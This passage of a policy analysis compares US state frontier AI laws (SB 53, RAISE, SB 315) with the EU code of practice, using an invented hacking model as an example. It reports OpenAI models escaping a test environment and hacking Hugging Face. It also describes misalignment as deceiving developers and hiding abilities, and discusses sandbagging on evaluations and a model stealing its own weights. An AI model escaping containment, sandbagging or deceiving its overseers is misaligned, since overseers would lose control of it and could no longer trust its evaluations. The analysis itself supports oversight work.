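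A fixed threshold can also cover too many models. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models would probably exceed the EU's threshold within months. The legal category is meant for models that match the most advanced ones, and as the frontier advances, a model trained with 2 × 10²⁵ operations is less and less likely to match them. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on local firms.

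Defenders of the thresholds favor training compute because a developer can easily estimate it before training starts, when there is no model to test. They do not claim that it measures danger, and the Commission itself calls it "an imperfect proxy". But a capability threshold would require every developer to run difficult evaluations just to find out whether the law applied to it. Defenders see the compute threshold as a first filter that picks out the few companies whose models deserve closer study, and that officials can correct as the technology changes. California's expert working group, whose report the Assembly committee quotes, added that lawmakers should be able to change the metric as well as the number.

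This is a good defence of using compute to decide whom to examine first. But it works only if someone can and will update the filter, and in the states only the legislature can. An earlier version of SB 53 would have let the attorney general change by regulation which developers the law covered. Legislators removed that power and instead told the Department of Technology to recommend changes by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. The department must consider whether developers can tell in advance that they are covered and whether outsiders can verify it. Both considerations favour using compute over capability tests.

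In New York, the 10²⁶ figure is in the statute, and the supervising office probably cannot change it by rule. The office can recommend amendments in its annual reports starting in 2028. The Illinois emergency management agency can do the same starting in 2029.

The European Commission has much more freedom. It can change the threshold, or add benchmarks and other indicators, through a delegated act, which is secondary legislation that does not require reopening the AI Act. An internal Commission note listed a review of the compute threshold among the priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). In April, however, Bertuzzi reported that the Commission had not committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had urged one. In the meantime, the Commission can still designate an efficient but dangerous model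 individually if it learns of the model in time.

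## Published safety plans, release reports and audits in US state law

SB 53 requires every large frontier developer to publish a frontier AI framework and follow it. According to the findings at the start of the statute, in AGORA's copy, the major developers had already begun to write and publish these frameworks voluntarily, but not all of them reported enough to protect the public. Most of a developer's other duties under SB 53 depend on what it wrote in its framework.

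### A year under SB 53

Suppose the developer of the hacking model earned $600 million last year, which makes it a large frontier developer this year. It starts the year by publishing a framework, which must cover ten topics. The company must describe how it sets the thresholds at which a model might pose a catastrophic risk, how it tests for them, and what safeguards it applies when test results are worrying. It must also explain how it reviews those tests and safeguards before it deploys a model or uses it extensively in-house. The framework must cover outside assessors, the security of unreleased model weights (the trained parameters), the company's response to critical safety incidents, and the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets round the company's oversight. The remaining topics are industry standards, internal governance and updates to the framework.

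The company must describe how it "approaches" each topic, which leaves it a lot of discretion. A developer that rarely hires outside assessors could apparently comply by saying so.

The framework covers only catastrophic risk, which means a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage. The incident must involve expert help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime by an unsupervised model, or a loss of control of the model. The definition excludes risks from information that is already publicly available in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model, lawful activity of the federal government, and harm caused by the model in combination with other software if the model did not materially contribute. A fall in a company's share price does not count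 as property damage.

Our developer would have to treat its model as a catastrophic risk if the model might attack a power grid by itself. The definition probably does not cover the risk that a criminal will use the model as an expert adviser and direct each step of the attack, because the clause on expert help is limited to weapons of mass destruction. The definition also covers only "foreseeable" risks, so an ability that nobody could have foreseen may fall outside it until someone finds it. The original surprise argument was about this kind of ability.

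In March the company finishes the model and tests it according to its framework. SB 53 doesn't prescribe any tests or set a score above which a model is too dangerous to sell.

The transparency report is due at or before launch. It must give the company's website, a way to contact the company, the release date, the languages and kinds of output the model supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on them. A large developer must also summarize the risk assessments it made under its framework and their results, the role of outside evaluators and any other steps it took to follow the framework. It can put all of this in a system card, the technical document that companies usually publish with a new model.

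The company may redact what it must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It has to describe the kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. For a model capable of hacking, the redactions could be extensive and still legitimate, since a full account of the tests might help attackers. Readers would then largely have to trust the company's summary.

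Nobody in the state government has to read the report before the launch. The company just posts it on its own website.

A new report is due when the company deploys a substantially modified version of the model, but it can be hard to tell whether a modification is substantial, as a dispute about Google shows. Gallagher describes the dispute in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written on behalf of the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks companies' safety policies. In its own framework, Google promises new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026 Google released an updated version of Deep Think, a reasoning mode of Gemini 3. The updated version scored 84.6 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro.

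A Google spokesperson told the group that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied, and later added that Google had done further safety evaluations before launch. A week after the launch, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on the new model, in which case people used an unannounced frontier model for seven days. If Google's account was right, the company had more than doubled a test score by changing how it ran an existing model, as one would expect from the revised surprise argument, and considered the old evaluations good enough.

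The developer's regular summaries to the Office of Emergency Services must cover "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, so a company that makes few assessments will have little to summarise. The summaries are confidential and exempt from California's public records law, and only staff with a specific need to know may see them.

SB 53 does not require companies to monitor a model while training or testing it. In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to add such a duty, along with stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). OpenAI had lobbied against SB 53 a year earlier. It made the request a month after learning that two of its models had escaped a test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Darren Kimura, who heads an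 AI control systems company, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the extra costs could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors, but that the safeguards might also be necessary.

The company must review its framework at least once by the end of the year and update it "as appropriate".

| Duty of a large developer | Deadline under SB 53 | Who receives the information |
|---|---|---|
| Review the framework | At least once a year | Nobody, unless the company changes it |
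| Publish a materially changed framework, with a justification | Within 30 days | The public |
| Publish a transparency report | Before or at deployment of a new or substantially modified model | The public |
| Summarise assessments of risk from internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | Office of Emergency Services, in confidence |
| Report a critical safety incident | Within 15 days of discovery | Office of Emergency Services |
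| Disclose an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Within 24 hours | An appropriate authority, such as the police |
| Update an employee who has raised a concern anonymously | Every month | The employee |
| Share such concerns and the company's responses | Every quarter | Officers and directors, except any whom the employee accuses |

No official approves the framework, the tests, the report or the launch, and the law does not set a level of safety that a model must meet. The closest it comes is a statement of intent in the legislature's findings that collective safety will depend partly on developers taking due care in proportion to the foreseeable risks, and the attorney general cannot seek a penalty for a lack of due care.

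### New York's supervising office

The final RAISE Act copies most of this. The two states require nearly identical frameworks and transparency reports, and Morrison Foerster calls them identical. However, the New York State Senate's text requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each topic. That wording would give a New York official slightly stronger grounds for objecting to a vague framework.

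The larger difference is which agency that official would work for. California gave its emergency services office the job of receiving reports, while New York is creating a specialised office in its Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers. The law firm Davis Polk notes that the department can adopt regulations after giving notice and taking comments, and can ask for more information in the disclosure statement than the statute lists. Developers must renew that statement every two years, or sooner if its contents materially change or the model is transferred to a new owner.

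Governor Hochul had complained that the original bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amended law leaves many of the specifics to the new office, which could presumably decide how much detail a framework needs or what makes a model substantially modified. A rule setting a maximum level of risk would be much harder to defend as a way of implementing a disclosure law, especially since the legislature had just repealed a ban on unreasonably risky releases.

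New York's office can also share the summaries of risks from internal use with other parts of government, and the law tells it to consider sending them to the attorney general, who can sue. California's equivalent clause covers incident reports and whistleblowers' reports but does not mention these summaries. New York's law is not yet in force, so nobody knows how actively the office will use these powers.

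### Outside audits in Illinois

MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that OpenAI has endorsed the three states' similar laws as the basis of a de facto national standard. Illinois's law, SB 315, takes effect on 1 January 2027, the same day as New York's. Large developers will send their summaries of internal-use risks to the state's emergency management agency, according to the Illinois Senate GOP (2026).

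Illinois differs from California and New York mainly in requiring a yearly outside audit. When SB 53 was before the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, it would have required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2030 to check whether they had substantially complied with their own safety protocols. Legislators later removed this requirement, as New York's had done with the audit in the RAISE Act. Illinois's audits will start in 2028, two years earlier than California's would have.

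Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) presents the audit as part of a wider move from transparency to independent verification. Under the other two laws, a regulator mostly sees what the company chose to write, whereas an auditor can ask for the underlying records. The official summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) mentions rules on the auditor's access, reporting, retention and publication.

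Suppose our developer promised in its framework to have two separate teams attack its safeguards before any launch, but used only one because it was in a hurry. Its transparency report might truthfully describe that team's work without mentioning that there was no second team. Outsiders would have trouble noticing, but an auditor who compared the framework with the test records should find that the second team's test was missing.

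The same auditor would not object if the framework had promised only one team. SB 315 requires an audit of whether the company complies with its own framework, so a company with a lax framework can still pass.

### Penalties and whistleblowers

In California, only the attorney general can sue for penalties. The grounds are the same as in New York: a missing document, a false statement, an unreported incident or a breach of the developer's own framework. The amount depends on the severity of the violation, up to $1 million. Illinois has the same caps as New York, $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Only the Illinois attorney general can enforce that state's law, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. New York's statute expressly does not create a right for private citizens to sue.

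These are small sums for the companies concerned. Gallagher put Anthropic's annual revenue in early 2026 at nearly $20 billion. At that rate, the company would earn the maximum California penalty in less than half an hour. The statute doesn't explain how to count violations. If each day of non-compliance or each affected model counted separately, the total could become more serious. A company might also lose customers after a public finding that it had broken its safety promises.

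The penalty clauses in the California and New York laws cover only large developers, so a smaller developer that ignored its reporting duties would break the law but face no penalty under it.

Frontier developers of any size may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. Large developers also may not make such statements about their compliance with their frameworks. A statement is exempt if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. This exception does not cover violations of the framework itself, so a company that honestly misread its own commitment could still owe a penalty.

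SB 53 also protects some employees who report problems to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk. The company may not retaliate against them or use a contract to silence them, and large developers must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel.

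If an employee sues and shows that reporting probably contributed to a penalty such as dismissal, the company must prove that it would have taken the same action anyway. It must do so by clear and convincing evidence, which is a demanding standard. The employee can also ask for a temporary order while the case is pending, and the court can order a losing company to pay the employee's legal fees.

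The main weakness is that the law protects only a "covered employee", meaning one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The bill earlier protected employees generally, but legislators narrowed it. An engineer on the product team who sees an alarming test result is probably not covered.

California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report what they reasonably believe to be a violation of law. But SB 53 does not require a particular level of safety, so a dangerous launch might not break any law. SB 53 would protect a member of the safety team who reported such a danger, but a product engineer who reported the same thing might have no protection under either law.

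New York's law has no whistleblower protections, as Davis Polk points out. Illinois's does, according to Illinois Senate Democrats.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The duty to follow one's own framework was first publicly tested within weeks. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, and treated it as its first model with "High" cybersecurity capability. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* said the company had no definitive evidence that the model reached this level. The rating still restricted the model's release under the Preparedness Framework, a policy on severe risks that OpenAI wrote and applies itself. Fortune (2026) reported at the launch that the policy bars the release of a model rated High until the company has put safeguards in place.

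The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had launched the model without some required safeguards, specifically those against misalignment. A misaligned model pursues aims that its developer did not intend, for instance by deceiving its developer, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. The group argued that the High rating triggered these safeguards and that SB 53 had made the commitment legally binding, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026).

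OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It read its framework as requiring the misalignment safeguards only if a model combined High cybersecurity capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. It had found no such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex, based on substitute tests and the judgement of internal experts. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had tried to clarify the intent in the report released with the model.

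The critics disputed both steps. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, did not find the wording ambiguous. The Midas Project added that OpenAI could not show that the model lacked long-range autonomy, because the company admitted it had no definitive test for this and an earlier, weaker model had already led benchmarks for autonomous work. The group also argued that even if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the launch.

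That last criticism seems to me too important to leave to the company's discretion.

If a company can decide what its framework means in the same document that announces a launch, it can choose the reading that permits the launch.

A court would first have to decide which document was OpenAI's frontier AI framework in February, because the company did not publish the one it wrote specifically for regulators until May. If it was the Preparedness Framework, the court would have to interpret the disputed passage. If OpenAI's reading was wrong, the company would have broken its framework, even if it held that reading sincerely. If the reading was right, the court would then have to decide whether the framework let OpenAI rely on substitute tests and expert judgement about autonomy. The court would not separately decide whether GPT-5.3-Codex was safe enough to release.

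The attorney general's office told Nolan that it could not comment on investigations, including whether one existed. No public enforcement action has been reported since. In July, after the Hugging Face breach, Fortune (2026) reported that experts were again asking whether OpenAI had properly implemented its misalignment safeguards, this time for large-scale internal use.

The Midas Project made a second set of allegations in September, which may be easier to judge. OpenAI's May *Frontier Governance Framework* has risk tiers for cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI committed to assigning each new model a tier in each category, but that the system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra contained none. OpenAI again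 said it was confident that it had complied. It described the Preparedness Framework, under which it had published evaluations of these models, as the foundation of its approach.

That may be a reasonable answer for cyberattacks and weapons, which both documents cover. It is weaker for loss of control, because the Midas Project says that the Preparedness Framework does not assess that risk. OpenAI also could not fully answer the charge by showing that it had assigned the tiers in private, because SB 53 requires the transparency report to summarise the results of catastrophic-risk assessments made under the framework. The definition of catastrophic risk includes a model escaping its developer's control.

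### Weakening a plan instead of breaking it

SB 53 lets a company change a framework it finds inconvenient and publish the required justification up to 30 days later. The law doesn't say what counts as a good justification. The developer of the hacking model could apparently delete its rule against launching such models on Monday, launch on Tuesday and publish the explanation three weeks later. It could not claim in the meantime to be following the old rule, because that would be a false statement.

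It is safer still to promise little from the start, as Gallagher argues Anthropic did. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy had committed it to put certain safeguards in place or pause if a model reached a certain capability. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law. In Gallagher's account, this framework defines risk tiers but attaches no binding safeguards to them, while the more detailed policy remains voluntary.

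In February 2026 Anthropic issued version 3.0 of its voluntary policy, which dropped the central commitment to pause. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, explained that it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He did not think that Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements under this pressure, but any strict gate that a company applies to itself gives it a reason to find that its model has not reached the threshold.

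If Gallagher's description is accurate, dropping the commitment to pause did not break SB 53, because the commitment was never in the framework that the law enforces. The law may discourage ambitious promises, because the attorney general can enforce a precise commitment more easily than a promise to "consider appropriate measures." In August 2025, xAI adopted a rule against deploying any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9 percent, on the grounds that the rule did not apply to coding models. SB 53 was not yet in force, but if it had been, the numerical limit would have made xAI's decision easy to challenge, and a vaguer rule would have protected the company better.

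A framework must at least cover all ten topics, including how the company applies mitigations, and the attorney general can seek a penalty for a framework that does not comply. One that sets risk tiers without explaining what happens when a model reaches them might not comply. New York's requirement of detail, and any rules its new office adopts, could raise this minimum.

Supporters of the laws regard the flexibility as an advantage. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for prescriptive rules. The policy analyst Dean Ball has made a similar case for SB 53, as Gallagher acknowledges. A company that discovers one of its tests no longer measures anything useful should be able to replace it quickly, and a legislature would take much longer. Publication also lets journalists, customers and legislators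 compare the old framework with the new one.

This is a good reason to keep technical tests out of statutes, but a weaker one for letting each company write its own. Gallagher's alternative comes from accounting, where an independent board of experts writes the standards, a federal regulator oversees the board, and companies cannot choose the rules they are audited against. Such a board could revise its tests faster than a legislature could, and it would have no model of its own to sell. Frontier AI has no equivalent yet, so an Illinois auditor will have to work largely from what the developer wrote.

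### Putting the laws into practice

The most detailed study of how to implement SB 53 is *Trust but Verify*, which researchers at the Carnegie Endowment, GovAI and other institutions published in November 2026. They see the law as a response to an evidence dilemma, in which legislating too early may entrench bad policies and waiting may leave the public exposed. SB 53 relies on companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, while public bodies check the companies' claims.

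The researchers find that several early choices will shape the system for years, including which companies it covers, how detailed frameworks must be and how officials sort through information about incidents. They conclude that California needs to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models and make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. It will also have to prepare for AI that fully automates AI research, which could make capabilities grow very quickly. They regard SB 53 as a first step and think more should follow.

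Several contributors have since joined organisations with a stake in the outcome. One writer now works at California's Office of Emergency Services, another works at Anthropic, and Ball, who was on the advisory group, has joined OpenAI. Readers should consider this when weighing a study that favours trusting companies with so much of the work, though it doesn't make the findings wrong.

The rules for checking companies' disclosures are less developed than the rules requiring them. Under SB 53, the Office of Emergency Services must review incident reports, but it has no express power to inspect a model, repeat a test or demand the records behind a transparency report. The state's public reporting will also be limited. From 1 January 2027, the office must publish anonymised, aggregated reports on incidents each year, and the attorney general must do the same for whistleblowers' reports. Neither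 has to report on the summaries of risks from internal use, so the public may learn least about unreleased models.

California also has two new laws on auditors, SB 813 and AB 1405. SB 813 began in 2025 as a proposal for the state to designate private bodies to certify AI developers. AB 1405 began as a bill to make AI auditors enrol with a state agency and to let the public report their misconduct. Such measures could supply some of the qualified, independent assessors that the Carnegie study calls for. They could also help with Illinois's audits, since the same few developers operate in both states. But a register of auditors does not require developers to hire one, and how demanding certification is depends on the standard used.

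## Risk assessment and the release decision under the EU code

Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers (roughly what US state law calls developers) to assess and mitigate systemic risk, but it does not set a level of risk at which they must keep a model off the market. That condition comes from the code of practice's safety and security chapter, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces in full.

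Markus Anderljung, first author of the 2023 paper *Frontier AI Regulation*, was one of the nine independent experts who led the drafting of Samwald, Bengio and colleagues' *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. The chapter looks a lot like the safety standards in that 2023 paper, but without the licence.

*Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed the code. CSET reported that when the code came out in July 2025, Google and Mistral also voiced support and Meta refused to sign. xAI signed this chapter but not the ones on transparency and copyright.

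The benefit of signing the code is a little unclear. CSET describes it as a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators will assume a company that follows the code complies with the Act. But the code's objectives, in the copy by Samwald and colleagues, state that following it is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. Signing should therefore make dealing with the AI Office easier, but the Office could still decide that a signatory had broken Article 55.

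### Framework, risks and tests

Suppose the developer of the hacking model has signed the code and wants to sell the model in Europe. It first needs a Safety and Security Framework, the EU counterpart of the frontier AI framework in US state law. The company must approve the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about the model, and at least two weeks before the model goes on the market. It must then send the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days.

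In its framework, the company has to explain how it decides whether a risk is acceptable and which safeguards it would need at each level of risk. It also has to estimate when its models will reach the next level, and state whether outsiders, such as governments, influence the decision to proceed. A framework that defined risk tiers without attaching safeguards to them, as Gallagher says Anthropic's Californian one does, would not meet the safeguards requirement. The framework must also be "state-of-the-art", so a company could not comply just by accurately describing poor practice.

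The provider then identifies the model's systemic risks. It must always consider four:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks
- loss of human control over the model
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers

The provider must also look for other risks, including risks to public health and fundamental rights. This range of risks is wider than SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, which probably leaves out a criminal who uses the hacking model as an expert adviser. The EU's category of cyber offence expressly includes making attacks much easier for malicious people. For each risk, the provider writes scenarios, such as one in which a gang with little technical skill uses the model to shut down hospital networks.

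The provider then analyses the risks. It collects outside evidence, such as research papers and records of past incidents, tests the model, works out how each scenario might unfold, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. The estimate can be a rating such as "moderate" instead of a number, if the method behind it is state-of-the-art.

Fixed tests find only the abilities their designers thought to look for, which is a problem if the original surprise argument is right. The code therefore also requires open-ended testing for "unexpected behaviours, capability boundaries, or emergent properties". It does not specify how much of this testing is enough, though it treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most risks and evaluation methods.

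Qualified outside evaluators must normally test the model too. A provider that searches early and finds no suitable evaluators can go ahead without them, but must allow for the extra uncertainty when it assesses the risk. A provider can also skip outside tests for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. To qualify, the new model must score no higher than the old one on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor gains that do not materially raise the risk. The provider must also have no other reason to think the new model is more dangerous.

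The earlier model in this comparison need not have gone through the code's process if it was on the market before the code came out. This exemption should rarely help a company with a new frontier model, which will usually score higher than its predecessors on the benchmarks.

### Drawing out a model's full abilities

A weak test can make a dangerous model look harmless. Suppose the hacking model fails to break into a practice network when it has no tools and only one attempt, but succeeds when it can run code, keep notes and try 50 times. The first result is weak evidence of what a determined criminal could do with the model.

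The code requires providers to use at least state-of-the-art techniques for drawing out a model's abilities (which it calls "elicitation"). Examples include adjusting the scaffolding, the tools and the computing used per answer, fine-tuning the model, and writing better prompts. Testers must get at least as much out of the model as the relevant attackers could, such as a skilled criminal gang if the scenario involves one. They must also at least match ordinary customers' use of the model, so if customers will use it inside a coding agent, the testers need an equivalent agent.

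Testers must also reduce the chance that the model deliberately underperforms (sandbagging). Where appropriate, the evaluation team should have access to the version with the fewest safeguards, because a model that refuses to attack a network may still be able to do it.

These rules cover only the techniques that exist when the model is tested. The safety margin has to allow for later techniques, existing capabilities that the tests missed, and safeguards that people get around.

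### If the risk is not acceptable

For each of the four listed risks, the provider must have set risk tiers in its framework. The tiers have to be measurable and based on what models can do, and the model must not yet have reached at least one of them. The developer of the hacking model might set these:

| Tier for cyber offence (invented example) | What the model can do unaided | Safeguards the framework requires |
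|---|---|---|
| 1 | Break into a small, poorly defended network | Filters that block requests for attacks |
| 2 | Break into a well-defended company network | Filters, plus access for vetted customers only |
| 3 | Break into many well-defended networks at once | No release until the company has stronger safeguards |

The model is in tier 2. The provider decides whether each risk is acceptable and then whether the overall risk is acceptable, allowing for the safety margin. If the provider's vetting system is not ready, it has no basis under its own framework for calling the cyber risk acceptable.

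If a model's risk is unacceptable, or the provider can reasonably foresee that it soon will be, the provider must hold back or restrict the model, add safeguards and repeat the process from risk identification onwards. The code does not limit the number of rounds, so a provider can keep trying until it gets an acceptable result.

The rule covers development and use as well as sale. Read literally, it requires a company that finds an unacceptable risk during training to address that risk before continuing. SB 1047, by contrast, would have let a developer train a model that was too dangerous to release.

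Safeguards can include filtering the training data, monitoring what users ask, training the model to refuse, or opening access gradually. They have to withstand deliberate attempts to defeat them, so a model that refuses to attack a hospital but complies once someone rewords the request would not meet the requirement.

Providers must also protect the model against theft. They must guard against outside attackers comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million, and against insiders, including the model itself. The code's security commitment does not apply to a model that is less capable than one that anybody can download.

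### The Model Report

Before launch, the provider writes a Model Report for the AI Office. Its central part is a detailed justification of why the risks are acceptable, including the safety margin. The provider must also list the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. For the hacking model, one such condition might be outsiders finding a reliable way past the filters.

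The report must give the results of all relevant tests, explain how the testers elicited the model's abilities, and include at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each test. The samples let an official check whether, for instance, the model failed because the task was too hard or because the test software crashed. The provider must also describe how it intends to develop the model over the next six months.

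The AI Office sees far more than any US state official does. Only national security law can justify redactions in what it receives, whereas a Californian transparency report can leave out trade secrets. The public may see less, however, because providers have to publish summaries only where this is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk. CSET criticises the chapter for limiting outside scrutiny in this way.

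The provider must submit the report by the time the model goes on the market, and can do so as late as launch day. If the AI Office considers the provider to be acting in good faith, the full report can arrive up to 15 business days late, provided that an interim version with the justification comes without delay. Customers could be using the hacking model for three weeks before any official has the test results.

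### A gate that the provider applies

The code's conditions for release are fairly demanding, but the provider judges whether it has met them. The provider gives the AI Office its reasons for going ahead and can launch without the Office's agreement. It also chooses the standard it must meet, which SB 1047 would have set by statute.

Critics object that a company should not decide how much danger from its own product the public must accept. CSET takes the problem seriously, citing assessments in which almost no company had defined how much risk it would accept. In reply, CSET points to criteria fixed in advance.

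The code does not forbid providers from loosening their tiers, and it lets them update their frameworks "as appropriate". It is unclear whether the two-week deadline before a launch applies to updates or only to the first version. But a provider that rewrote its tiers to move the hacking model from tier 2 to tier 1 would have to record the change and the reason in a changelog, justify the new tiers, and give the AI Office the unredacted text within five business days. These requirements are a stronger check than California's 30-day rule for changed frameworks.

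CSET's reply is weaker when a company's standard was too low from the start, because the company can set its criteria a year ahead and follow them faithfully. The only remedy then is for the AI Office to reject the company's justification, which it would probably do after the launch.

### After release

Between full assessments, providers run lighter evaluations, such as automated tests, at trigger points that they choose and justify in their frameworks. A trigger point can be a date, an amount of training compute, a stage of development, or a change such as a wider group of users, more compute per answer or access to new tools.

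Providers also have to monitor released models. They can collect users' complaints, pay people who find flaws, search public forums and known malware for signs of misuse, or study logs in ways that protect privacy. They must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, to its written reasoning if available, and to the version with the fewest safeguards. Providers may not sue evaluators who follow the rules, and normally can't delay the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days. They don't have to give this access for a model that is similarly safe or safer.

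A provider must carry out a new full assessment and update its Model Report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification no longer holds. The code gives several examples and also sets some fixed intervals.

| Event or interval | What the provider must do | When |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger point in the framework | Lighter evaluation | On reaching it |
| Material change in the model's abilities through post-training, new tools or more computing per answer | Full assessment and updated Model Report | Before release if the provider makes and releases the change; otherwise within a reasonable time |
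| Material change in how people use the model | Full assessment and updated Model Report | Within a reasonable time |
| Serious incident or near miss involving the model or a similar one | Full assessment and updated Model Report | Within a reasonable time |
| Better tests, or evidence that the old ones misled | Full assessment and updated Model Report | Within a reasonable time |
| Model is still among the provider's most capable on the market | Full assessment and updated Model Report | At least every six months |
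| Model has been on the market for a year, or the framework looks inadequate sooner | Review of the framework and of the company's adherence to it | Whichever comes first |

The six-month update is unnecessary if the model has not changed, if the provider will release a more capable one within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer.

In the clause on incidents, a "similar" model can belong to another company. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, a rival signatory with a comparable model may therefore have had to reconsider its own Model Report, even though its model had caused no incident.

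### An upgrade after three months

Suppose the hacking model goes on sale to vetted customers on 1 March. By 1 June the company has trained a better version with more reinforcement learning and wants to release it as an update.

1. The extra training reaches a trigger point, so the company runs its automated tests. The model now breaks into nine of ten practice networks. In March it managed six.
2. The company considers whether this undermines the justification it gave in March. A material change in ability through further post-training is one of the code's own examples, so it would have trouble dismissing a jump of this size.
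3. It starts a full assessment. It can reuse earlier work that is still appropriate, so it might keep its March results on manipulation and repeat the cyber tests, again with the best available tools and scaffolding.
4. It compares the results with its tiers. If the new version can attack many networks at once, it is in tier 3, and the company must hold back the update until it has stronger safeguards and has assessed the risk again.
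5. If the company finds the risk acceptable, it finishes an updated Model Report, with a changelog, before any customer gets the new version.
6. It gives the AI Office access to the updated report within five business days of approving it.

The March version can stay on sale throughout, as long as the company still considers its risks acceptable. As with the March version, the company applies its own release test to the upgrade, and no official has to approve the result. The company also decides whether a change is material, so if the score had gone from six networks to seven, it might have released the update without a new report.

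The EU code is more specific here than SB 53, which leaves large developers to define "substantial modification" themselves. Google defended its updated Deep Think mode by pointing out that it ran on a model the company had already evaluated. That argument would be incomplete for a signatory to the code, because running the same model with more computation per answer is a reason for a new assessment if it materially changes what the model can do.

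The timing is different if the improvement comes from outside the company. If a customer builds a scaffold in June that gets the March version into nine networks out of ten, the company has no update to hold back, because it has not changed anything. It has to notice the improvement through its monitoring, and then has a "reasonable amount of time" to complete the new report. In the meantime, the model is on sale with the extra ability. A customer who fine-tunes the model instead will rarely use enough computing to take on a provider's duties.

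### The AI Office's powers

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission, acting through the AI Office, has been able to enforce these rules. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, describes its powers. Under Article 91 the Commission can demand documents and information. Under Article 92 it can evaluate a model, itself or through experts, and demand the access needed to do so. Under Article 93 it can order a provider to comply with its duties, reduce a risk, restrict the model in the EU, withdraw it or recall it. A structured dialogue normally comes first, in which the provider can offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding.

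Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider for breaking the rules, giving false or incomplete answers, or refusing access to a model. A company with a turnover of $20 billion, close to Anthropic's annualized revenue in early 2026, could be fined up to $600 million. California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation.

The provider decides for itself whether to release a model, but these powers allow the AI Office to challenge that decision. If the AI Office thought the developer of the hacking model had accepted too much risk, it could ask for the test records, run its own tests and, after the dialogue, order the company to restrict the model.

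In practice this depends on having enough staff. The evaluation unit had 36 when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). A year earlier, the experts who led the drafting of the chapter had called for the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100. They also wanted a unit to watch for new developments in AI, because nobody had that job. The AI Office has since appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing and opened a channel for whistleblowers (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

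The Digital Omnibus, an EU law amending the AI Act, postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems to 2027 and 2028, but Cornelißen notes that the powers over general-purpose models took effect as planned.

### Enforcement so far

Mätzler reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, with extra questions about Article 55 for providers of models with systemic risk. In Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the questions covered how companies prevent people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model after release. The Commission also asked more than 30 companies about copyright.

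Virkkunen did not name the companies but said the Commission had left out some providers because it was already in close contact with them. In September, after several incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a spokesman said publicly that the Commission could recall models "in extreme cases". Cornelißen thinks this kind of statement is new but that a recall is unlikely.

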